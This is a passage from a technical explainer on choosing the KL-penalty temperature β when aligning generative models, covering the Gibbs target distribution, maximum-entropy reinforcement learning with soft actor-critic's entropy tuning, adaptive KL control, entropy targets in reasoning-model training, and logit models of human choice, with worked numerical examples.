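# Choosing the temperature of the target distribution when aligning generative models

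## What is a reward-induced target distribution, and what does its temperature do?

A generative model is a program that produces outputs, such as texts or images, at random, with a definite probability for each possible output. Developers usually build one in two stages. First, they train it to imitate a very large collection of data. Then, in a stage called post-training or alignment, they adjust it so that its outputs score better on some measure of quality. This measure, the reward, is a function r that assigns a number r(y) to every output y. The number may come from another model trained on people's comparisons of answers, or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass.

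Few developers want to maximize the reward alone, because doing so can erode the fluency and range the model gained in the first stage, and the reward is seldom an exact measure of what people want. A common method therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the reference model (π_ref), which is the model before reward training. The temperature, β, is the coefficient on that penalty.

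With the penalty in place, exactly one probability distribution over outputs is optimal. We get this target distribution, p_β, by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The temperature β sets how strongly this distribution favors high-reward outputs, so choosing β means choosing the distribution that training aims for.

### Where the target comes from

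The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a trained model q and the reference it is

KL(q‖π_ref) = E_q[log q(y) − log π_ref(y)],

where E_q means the average over outputs that q produces. The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. At one nat, the outputs of q are on (geometric) average e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under q as under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q can produce something that the reference never would. Engineers estimate it by sampling, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course on post-training, explains: they let the model in training write a reply, compute the log-probability of that reply under both models, and subtract.

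The KL-regularised objective is then

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β·KL(q‖π_ref).

For a language model there is one such objective per prompt, and everything below holds for each prompt separately. To find the best q, start from the candidate answer,

p_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where Z is only the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

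log p_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Now measure the divergence from q to this candidate, instead of to the reference. Substituting the line above,

KL(q‖p_β) = E_q[log q(y) − log p_β(y)] = KL(q‖π_ref) − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the right are just −J(q)/β. Rearranging,

J(q) = β·[log Z − KL(q‖p_β)].

Since log Z does not depend on q, the only way to raise J is to shrink KL(q‖p_β), which reaches its minimum of zero only at q = p_β. So p_β is the unique optimum, where J equals β·log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof under two mild conditions: the reward has an upper bound, and the reference gives every output positive probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

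The identity also shows that any other distribution q falls short of the best score by exactly β·KL(q‖p_β). A neural network cannot represent every distribution, so the best it can do is the one it can represent with the smallest divergence to p_β, which may still be far from p_β. Fan also points out that practical algorithms optimise approximations of J rather than J itself. For both reasons, a trained model may not reach the target.

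Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) use the same objective and target for image generators in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the identity to the random noise from which a generator starts, giving more weight to noise that produces high-reward images. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to work on control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. He also notes that a uniform reference turns the objective into that of entropy-regularised control.

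### Three replies

Suppose a reference model can give only three replies to a question. It gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, which makes C the best reply, though the model rarely gives it.

At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the three probabilities by these gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which add up to Z ≈ 1.749. Dividing by Z gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The rest of the table repeats these steps at other temperatures.

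| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (the reference) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.00 | 3.0 |

A model that always gives C gets a reward of 2, the highest possible, and has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats. At β = 1 its score on the objective is therefore 2 − 3.0 = −1.0. This is lower than the target's score of 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, and also lower than the 0.35 scored by the reference, which has had no reward training. At β = 0.1 the model that always gives C scores 1.70, within a thousandth of the optimum.

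The clearest way to see what β does is to compare two outputs. Z cancels, leaving

p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

A reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by e, and an advantage of 2β multiplies them by e². Under the reference model, reply C is 14 times less probable than A, but its reward is higher by 2. The two become equally probable when exp(2/β) = 14, or β ≈ 0.76. More generally, a rarer output with a higher reward becomes more probable than a common one once β falls below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds against it. Two outputs with equal reward keep their reference odds at every temperature.

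As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every output and the target approaches the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability moves onto the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions as in the reference. If two correct answers have reference probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and everything else is wrong, their target probabilities approach two thirds and one third. Dymetman also gives the upper limit that the KL divergence from the reference approaches as β shrinks, which is −log of the total reference probability of the best outputs. With C at 0.05, this limit is 3.0 nats, and the divergence is already very close to it at β = 0.1.

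The limit as β approaches zero is different from setting β to exactly zero. Without the penalty, every distribution over the highest-reward outputs is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. A very small penalty favours the distribution that keeps these outputs in the same proportions as the reference. An ideal optimiser would reach that target, but a real one may still end in mode collapse, where it produces only a few of the many good outputs.

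### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p_β has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability given evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this to reinterpret reward training, with the reference as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. Under this interpretation, training by reinforcement learning is variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

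Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, roughly "this output is as it should be", and gives it the probability exp(r(y)). The reward must therefore never exceed zero, which is a minor restriction because adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the target at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. This is a rare case in which one value of β is arguably the right one. Halving β squares the factor exp(r(y)), as if two independent judges had each found the text inoffensive.

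Most rewards are not log-probabilities, so Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the resulting distribution a Gibbs posterior, the usual term for a Bayesian update that uses a score in place of a true likelihood. For such rewards, Bayes' rule does not determine β, and Korbak and colleagues conceded that their view offered little guidance for these cases.

The view does separate whether the target describes the behaviour people want from whether training gets close to it. A model that gives poor replies because β was too low needs a different target, while one that never reached a good target needs better optimisation. Korbak and colleagues went further and concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They argued partly that maximising reward without the KL term makes a model degenerate, whereas divergence-minimising methods outside reinforcement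 learning work well. The choice of framework seems to be largely a matter of emphasis, because maximising reward with the KL term can be rewritten as minimising a divergence, and vice versa, with the same optimum.

### A value of β means nothing without the reward's scale

The reward and temperature affect the target only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. For example, rewards of 0, 10 and 20 at β = 1 produce the last row of the table, the one for β = 0.1. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by defining β as the penalty coefficient divided by the reward scale a. Because temperature is measured in reward per nat, two training runs that both report β = 0.1 may have very different targets if one scores replies from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10.

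Even when the reward scale is fixed, β alone does not determine how often the target is correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the odds of a correct output in the target are the reference odds times exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates the temperature β needed for a target that is correct 90% of the time. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so β must be about 0.23. If the reference is correct half the time, the odds must rise by a factor of only 9, so β is about 0.45. A reference that is already correct 90% of the time needs no change, so β is infinite. He proposes choosing the desired success rate and deriving β from it. This requires an estimate of the reference's success rate, which can be obtained from a batch of samples.

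Within one training run, the same β moves the target far from the reference on some prompts and barely moves it on others, depending on how the reference spreads its probability over good and bad answers.

### How fast the reward responds

There is an exact formula for this sensitivity, and it is simplest in terms of the inverse temperature λ = 1/β. Since p_β(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y)), raising λ slightly changes log p_β(y) at the rate r(y) − E[r], where E[r] is the mean reward under the target. Outputs above the mean gain probability and outputs below it lose. Averaging the effect over all outputs gives

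dE[r]/dλ = E[r·(r − E[r])] = Var(r),

the variance of the reward under the current target.

Because a variance is never negative, lowering β raises the target's mean reward, or leaves it unchanged if all outputs score the same. This is the reward used in training, so if it is an imperfect proxy, true quality may fall while the score rises, which is over-optimisation. Low temperatures also magnify errors in the reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward that is off by at most ε on every output moves the target by at most 2ε/β nats.

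The formula also shows where tuning β has an effect. For the three replies, the reward variance is 0.33 at the reference, 0.58 at β = 1, 0.50 at β = 0.5, and about 0.0002 at β = 0.1. About nine tenths of the possible gain in mean reward falls between β = 3 and β = 0.2. A search over evenly spaced values, such as 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, would miss everything below β = 1, where more than two thirds of the gain lies. Halving β at each step works better. With a 0/1 reward, the variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the target's success rate, so β matters most on prompts where the target succeeds about half the time. It has no effect on prompts where the reference always succeeds or always fails.

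Dong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the reference grows at the rate λ·Var(r) as λ rises. Dividing this by the reward's growth rate, Var(r), shows that the next unit of reward requires λ nats of divergence, so one more nat yields about β units of reward. This is the most concrete meaning of β. It also explains why later gains in reward require more divergence than early ones. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.85 nats and raises the reward by 0.57, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.9 nats and raises the reward by 0.62.

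For small λ, the gain in reward is about λ·Var(r) and the KL divergence is about λ²·Var(r)/2, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues reported roughly this relationship from real training runs in 2022, and Korbak and colleagues listed it among the things their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The small-λ formula suggests an explanation, but it describes the target distributions for different values of λ, and a model need not match any of these targets partway through training.

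### The other temperature, and the other β

Most users of language models know "temperature" as a setting for generating text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every possible next token, and the software divides those scores by the sampling temperature before converting them to probabilities. A value below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Sampling temperature involves no reward and doesn't change the network, whereas β acts during training and only through the reward.

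Lowering the sampling temperature and lowering β can have opposite effects. Suppose each of the three replies is a single token. Sampling from the reference at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving A 0.88, B 0.11 and C less than 0.01. A gains, although it is the worst reply, because it was already the most common. Even if the model has reached the β = 1 target, a sampling temperature of 0.5 cuts C from 0.21 to 0.13, while retraining at β = 0.5 would raise it to 0.52. A low sampling temperature sharpens the whole distribution, including the preferences inherited from the reference. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, control the two effects separately, with an exponent on the reference probabilities and a weight on the reward.

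A further difference appears in longer outputs, because the target p_β is a distribution over whole outputs while the sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete sequences. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves a total probability of 0.213 on answers that begin with a token whose continuation is uncertain, while a sampling temperature of 1/2 leaves 0.308. Both figures follow if, for example, that token has probability 0.4 and two equally likely continuations, and its rival has probability 0.6 and continuations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Token-level sampling compares 0.4 with 0.6, regardless of what comes next. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers reduces the first token's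 share further, because its probability is split between two answers of 0.2 each, while most of the rival's is in a single answer of 0.54.

Papers also differ in what they mean by β. Here it always means the coefficient on the KL penalty, as in Korbak and colleagues, so a low β gives a sharp target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses β for the inverse, with 1/β on the KL term, as do Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues in their formulas for the target. In those works, β = 0 gives the reference model and a larger β gives the reward more weight. Some papers use other letters for the coefficient itself, such as τ in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and α in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. The coefficient is also sometimes written λ, which Lambert treats as interchangeable with β, but Dymetman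 uses λ for 1/β.

In models of human choice, β often has a third meaning. It is a rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. It describes the people whose judgements went into the reward and is independent of the penalty that developers later apply to the model. The first two meanings can be told apart by looking at the objective, where a symbol that multiplies the KL term is a temperature and one that multiplies the reward is an inverse temperature.

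## How does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning set the temperature?

Much of the theory of the temperature comes from work on control, where developers often have no pretrained model to use as a reference. At each step a control program is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness and maximises

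Σ_t E[r(s_t, a_t) + α·H(π(·|s_t))],

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t. The entropy H is the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log N, for a policy that chooses evenly among N actions.

The maximum-entropy objective is the KL-regularised objective with a uniform reference. If the reference gives each of N actions probability 1/N, then KL(π‖π_ref) = log N − H(π), so subtracting β·KL is the same as adding β·H, apart from a constant. The coefficient α in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is therefore the temperature β.

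### Taxi routes and inference

The exponential form entered this field through inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers observe people's behaviour and try to recover the reward behind it. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and so do many distributions over behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. In a road network where each turn has a predictable result, this gives every route a probability proportional to exp(total reward). The formula contains no temperature because the method learns the reward's weights from the data, and their overall size has the same effect.

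They fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 withheld trips. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. Another model, which applied the exponential rule separately at each junction, reached 77%. The maximum-entropy model matched routes only slightly better than this one, but it gave the withheld routes about 2.9 times the probability, on geometric average.

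Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the same formula from Bayes' rule, as Korbak and colleagues later did for language models. Levine conditioned on every step being optimal and used a prior that made all actions equally likely, whereas Korbak and colleagues used the pretrained model as the prior.

### The soft value function

To find the best policy over many steps, start at the last one and work backwards. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking action a now plus the value of everything that follows, including later entropy bonuses. At the last step there is only one choice to make, so the result for p_β applies: the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), and its score is α times the log of the normalising sum. That score becomes the value V of the state, which enters Q one step earlier. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equations:

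Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α·log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Here s′ is the next state. Tasks with no fixed end also multiply V(s′) by a discount factor slightly below one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V would be the largest Q. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum, which approaches the true maximum as α approaches zero.

If two actions have Q = 1 and Q = 0, then at α = 1 the sum of exp(Q/α) is e + 1 ≈ 3.72, so V = log 3.72 ≈ 1.31, and the better action gets probability exp(1 − 1.31) ≈ 0.73. The other action has Q = 0, so the mean value of Q is also 0.73, and the rest of V is the entropy bonus.

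| α | Probability of the better action | Entropy bonus | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

At α = 5, nearly all of the state's value comes from having two actions to choose between. Neither action is worth more than 1, yet the state has a higher value than one with a single action worth 3. High temperatures thus favour states with many options, regardless of what those options lead to.

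Adding a reference policy barely changes the equations. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses V(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β) for language models, and multiplies the policy by π_ref(a|s). The sum over actions becomes an average weighted by the reference, so the bonus for having many options disappears. In the two-action example, a reference that gives both actions equal probability lowers V at a temperature of 1 from 1.31 to 0.62.

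"Uniform" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because a reference can be uniform over complete sequences or over the actions at each step. The entropy objective corresponds to a reference that is uniform over complete sequences. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Maximising entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A reference that is uniform at every junction gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, as does the competing model they describe, which assigns probabilities junction by junction. The two kinds of uniform reference agree only when every step offers the same number of actions and all sequences have the same length.

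### One temperature for the whole sequence

The temperature appears in the choice of each single action, yet it acts on the total. Where the next state follows with certainty from the action, Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}), so the log-probability of one action is (r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t))/α. Adding this up over a sequence cancels every intermediate V and leaves

log P(sequence) = (Σ_t r_t − V(s_1))/α.

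Text generation meets the condition because the state is the text so far and each token extends it. The effect on long outputs depends on how rewards are assigned. If every token earns a reward, an advantage of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at a temperature of 1. The same temperature therefore produces a much sharper distribution for long answers than for short ones.

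Language models more often receive one score at the end, which need not grow with length. Brown and colleagues show that without discounting, the KL divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. If a reward justifies 10 nats of divergence, it allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in a 100-token answer and 0.01 in a 1,000-token answer. If a program averages the penalty over L tokens but doesn't divide the final reward by L, its effective temperature is β/L instead of β.

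Conditioning on success gives wrong values when outcomes depend on chance. Levine shows that it replaces the expected value E[V(s′)] with log E[exp(V(s′))], in effect treating good luck as something the program can arrange. Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and a state worth 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but the formula gives 7.7, so the program would prefer the gamble to a guaranteed 5. Levine corrects this by letting the policy change while holding the environment's probabilities fixed, which restores the soft Bellman equations above.

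### Why a uniform reference suits robots and fails for text

A robot's action is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, each within fixed limits. Nearly any combination is a valid command, and a robot learning from scratch needs to try many of them, so spreading probability evenly is a reasonable default.

In text, almost every combination of tokens is gibberish. The language model GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step. Suppose that 100 of them are acceptable and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. With a uniform reference and α = 1, the acceptable tokens together get about 0.5% of the probability. Raising their share to 99% requires α ≈ 0.09. But at that temperature, a reward difference of 0.5 between two acceptable tokens multiplies the odds by more than 200, so most of the variety among good continuations is lost too. A pretrained reference already excludes the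 gibberish, so β can be chosen according to how much the reward should matter.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. The term also kept the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward was valid. A developer who uses a uniform reference can get the same objective by adding β·log π_ref to the reward, as Levine points out, but this still uses the pretrained model.

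An informed reference can also help robots. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses the action distribution of a planning algorithm as the reference for a learned policy. Intermediate penalties for departing from the planner did better than no penalty or copying the planner, and they worked on some tasks where both extremes failed.

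### Automatic tuning in soft actor-critic

Choosing α by hand is awkward because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as a policy improves. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proposed choosing how random the policy should be and letting the algorithm find α. Soft actor-critic trains critic networks to estimate Q and an actor network to represent the policy. Its rule for tuning α comes from maximising the total reward subject to an average entropy of at least H̄.

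The standard method for such a problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint. Here the price multiplies the entropy, so it is the temperature. The algorithm adjusts it by minimising

J(α) = E[−α·log π(a|s) − α·H̄] = α·(H(π) − H̄).

The slope of J with respect to α is H(π) − H̄, so a small step downhill raises α when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Haarnoja and colleagues alternate between updating the networks and taking one step on α. The convergence theory for this alternation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

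For the two actions worth 1 and 0, a target of 0.5 nats leads to α ≈ 0.72, with probability 0.8 on the better action. If both values are multiplied by 10, α settles at 7.2 and the policy stays the same, so an entropy target does not need to be adjusted to the scale of the reward. The target does have to be achievable. Two actions can't have more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of entropy, so with a target of 0.8 nats the temperature would rise without limit.

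The default target entropy is −dim(A), the negative of the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a simulated running robot with six motors. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. In one dimension, −1 nat is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 1/e ≈ 0.37, or about 18% of the range from −1 to 1. Haarnoja and colleagues list the value among their settings without deriving it, and it is best read as a rule of thumb. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it, but adds that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target.

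Haarnoja and colleagues tested the tuning rule directly on simulated control tasks, running five seeds of each algorithm. They compared automatic tuning with a fixed temperature that they had tuned separately for each task. Automatic tuning worked well on all the tasks, which removes the need to search for a temperature for each new one. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours and a three-fingered hand to turn a valve from camera images in 20 hours. The robot results support the algorithm as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the tuning. More recently, *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) has proposed constraining the entropy of a complete trajectory instead of the entropy at individual states.

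### What the entropy protects against

The walking robot had trained only on flat ground, but it could also handle a slope, wooden blocks and stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues attributed this robustness to entropy maximisation. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* and identified the conditions under which it holds.

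Their first theorem, on errors in the reward, shows that the maximum-entropy objective equals the mean reward a policy would earn if an adversary who knows the policy picked the worst reward function from a certain set around the original. They illustrate it with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. With a uniform reference and a temperature of 1, the adversary may subtract d(a) from each action's reward as long as the average of exp(d(a)) over the actions is at most 1. A policy that always takes the better action can lose up to log 2, so it earns at least 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time and guarantees a mean reward of 1.62, the most any policy can guarantee.

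The same algebra holds for any reference distribution and temperature β. If a proxy reward overrates outputs by amounts d(y), and the average of exp(d/β) under the reference is at most 1, then the true mean reward is at least as high as the KL-regularised objective. Raising β enlarges the set of errors that meet this condition, but an output with reference probability p can still be overrated by at most β·log(1/p). The theorem gives no guarantee for larger errors.

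Guaranteeing robustness to changes in the environment, such as a new obstacle, requires stronger conditions. The original reward must be positive, and the guarantee covers that reward only if the policy is trained on a more pessimistic one, built from the logarithm of the original plus a term for how random the environment is. That term is hard to compute without a model of the environment. For discrete actions, the policy's entropy sets a minimum size for the set of changes it can tolerate, so an entropy target also sets a minimum level of robustness. Eysenbach and Levine add that their set differs from the ones engineers normally use, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust in those more standard senses.

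Their experiments agree with the theory on the role of the temperature α. When they pushed an object off course mid-task, only the policy with the largest temperature withstood the larger disturbances. In a peg-insertion task, they moved the hole in the most damaging direction they could find. Standard and maximum-entropy training both nearly always succeeded when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

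### The adaptive KL controller

For language models, the counterpart of a minimum entropy is a KL budget. The two are equivalent when the reference is uniform over N possible outputs, because an entropy of at least H̄ then means a KL divergence of at most log N − H̄. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their version because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Each β has only one optimum, so this spread suggests that runs were stopping before they reached it, unless their reward models also differed.

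Their controller measures the divergence during training and updates β by

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t).

The error e_t is the relative distance from the target, cut off at 20% in either direction. With a gain of 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. If the target is 10 nats and the measured value is 11, β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, it rises by 2%. Because the changes are proportional to β, the rule behaves the same whether the right β is 0.01 or 10.

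They trained GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations, aiming for 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats, or about 0.4 per token, for positive sentiment. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward to a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so at β = 0.1 a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

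The controller can lower β too far early in training. Training begins with the model equal to the reference, so the divergence is zero and β falls by 2% at every update until the model approaches the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its initial value, and β may take as long to recover after the model overshoots. Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). Under adaptive control, the reward began to fall midway through training because the model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty outweighed the reward.

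### Fixing β or fixing the budget

For a single prompt, the two methods choose from the same family of targets. The divergence of p_β from the reference grows steadily as β falls, so each attainable budget K corresponds to one β. In practice, the budget usually limits the average divergence over prompts, and a single β still applies to all of them. The methods differ in whether β or the divergence stays fixed when something else changes.

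The three replies from the previous section have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the target lies 1.1 nats from the reference and produces the best reply 52% of the time. Dividing all the rewards by 10 while keeping β at 0.5 reduces the divergence to 0.007 nats and the best reply's probability to 7%. If we instead keep a divergence budget of 1.1 nats, β falls to 0.05 and the best reply's probability stays at 52%.

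If the rewards shrank only because someone rescaled the reward model, the budget is right and the fixed β undoes most of the training. If they shrank because the replies are almost equally good, the fixed β is right, because the budget uses 1.1 nats on differences that may be mostly noise.

A fixed β thus sets the trade-off between reward and divergence but not how far the model moves from the reference, while a fixed divergence budget does the reverse, so whichever quantity a developer fixes, the other is worth recording. A budget can also be impossible to meet. No reward can move the target for these three replies more than 3.0 nats, so a controller aiming for 4 would drive β towards zero. Even a model that reaches its budget may earn less reward than that divergence allows. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each divergence by reweighting samples from the reference,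 and found their models well below it after the standard amount of training. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Entropy targets in language-model training

Automatic entropy tuning came to language models when researchers began training reasoning models on verifiable rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) describes how, under GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others to the same question, entropy often falls throughout training until the model stops exploring. An entropy bonus should help, but its coefficient is hard to set. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with several fixed coefficients. A larger bonus raised accuracy on competition mathematics and lowered it on easy school problems. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy collapsed on both and the answers became much longer.

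Adding an entropy bonus α·H to an objective that already has a KL penalty β·KL gives a target proportional to π_ref^(β/(α+β))·exp(r/(α+β)). The bonus raises the temperature from β to α+β and also flattens the reference, which brings back some of the gibberish that the reference had made unlikely. Without a KL penalty, the reference in the target is uniform. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) limits the gibberish by computing the entropy over a smaller set of tokens, at the risk of leaving out useful ones.

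The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) sets a minimum entropy and drops the KL penalty. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its entropy bonus applies only while entropy is below a threshold, and the bonus coefficient rises by a fixed step when entropy is too low and falls by the same step otherwise. Zhang and colleagues, who cite a threshold of 0.2 per token, object that a model's initial entropy varies widely with the base model, the data and the sampling temperature, so the same threshold can have different effects in different runs. They instead set the target to a fraction of the initial entropy and give a larger bonus to questions the model usually gets wrong.

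On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average share of problems solved in one attempt from 43.9% with plain GRPO to 51.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 46.0% to 55.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The best competing method for preserving entropy reached 50.1% and 55.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from preventing entropy collapse rather than from the particular method used. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* compared an adaptive coefficient with a constant one and found similar test scores. The adaptive coefficient kept answers short, but with the constant one, entropy rose sharply midway through training and the model filled its answers with repeated reasoning.

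## What does a temperature mean in a model of human choice?

So far the reward has been taken as given. For a quality such as helpfulness there is no formula or automatic check, so developers learn the reward from people's choices between outputs. These choices are partly random, in that someone who prefers one reply will sometimes pick the other. The standard model of such choices has the same exponential form as the target distribution but its own temperature, called the choice noise, s.

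The model began with perception experiments, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe. Psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The closer the two were, the more random the answers became. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose an option with a probability equal to its intensity divided by the total intensity of all the options. This ratio rule needs positive numbers, and adding the same constant to every option changes its predictions. Replacing each reward with its exponential solves both problems and gives the logit rule:

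P(i) = exp(r_i/s) / Σ_j exp(r_j/s).

This is the target distribution with a uniform reference over the available options and s in place of β. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and s = 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

### Errors of perception

The economist Daniel McFadden applied the logit rule to decisions such as which route to take to work. In the usual derivation, a person perceives each option's value as r_i + s·ε_i and picks the option that seems best. The random errors ε_i are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

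Suppose the error for option i is x. Option i then wins if every other error ε_j is below x + (r_i − r_j)/s. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of these events, and the product is again a single exponential. Averaging over x, with t = e^(−x), gives

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·Σ_j exp((r_j − r_i)/s)) dt = 1 / Σ_j exp((r_j − r_i)/s),

which is the logit rule. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so people in this model misjudge the gap between two options by about 1.8s.

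The weak point is the assumption that errors follow a Gumbel distribution. There is no clear psychological reason why human errors should, but McFadden and, separately, John Yellott proved in the 1970s that no other distribution of independent errors gives exactly this rule.

### The cost of attention

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derived the same formula without assuming any error distribution. Their decision maker doesn't know the rewards at first but can study the options, losing s units of reward for each nat by which studying reduces uncertainty on average. This loss is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask.

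Let P⁰(i) be the overall probability of choosing option i, before any studying. The information that the person uses equals the average KL divergence from the eventual choice probabilities to P⁰. The person therefore maximises

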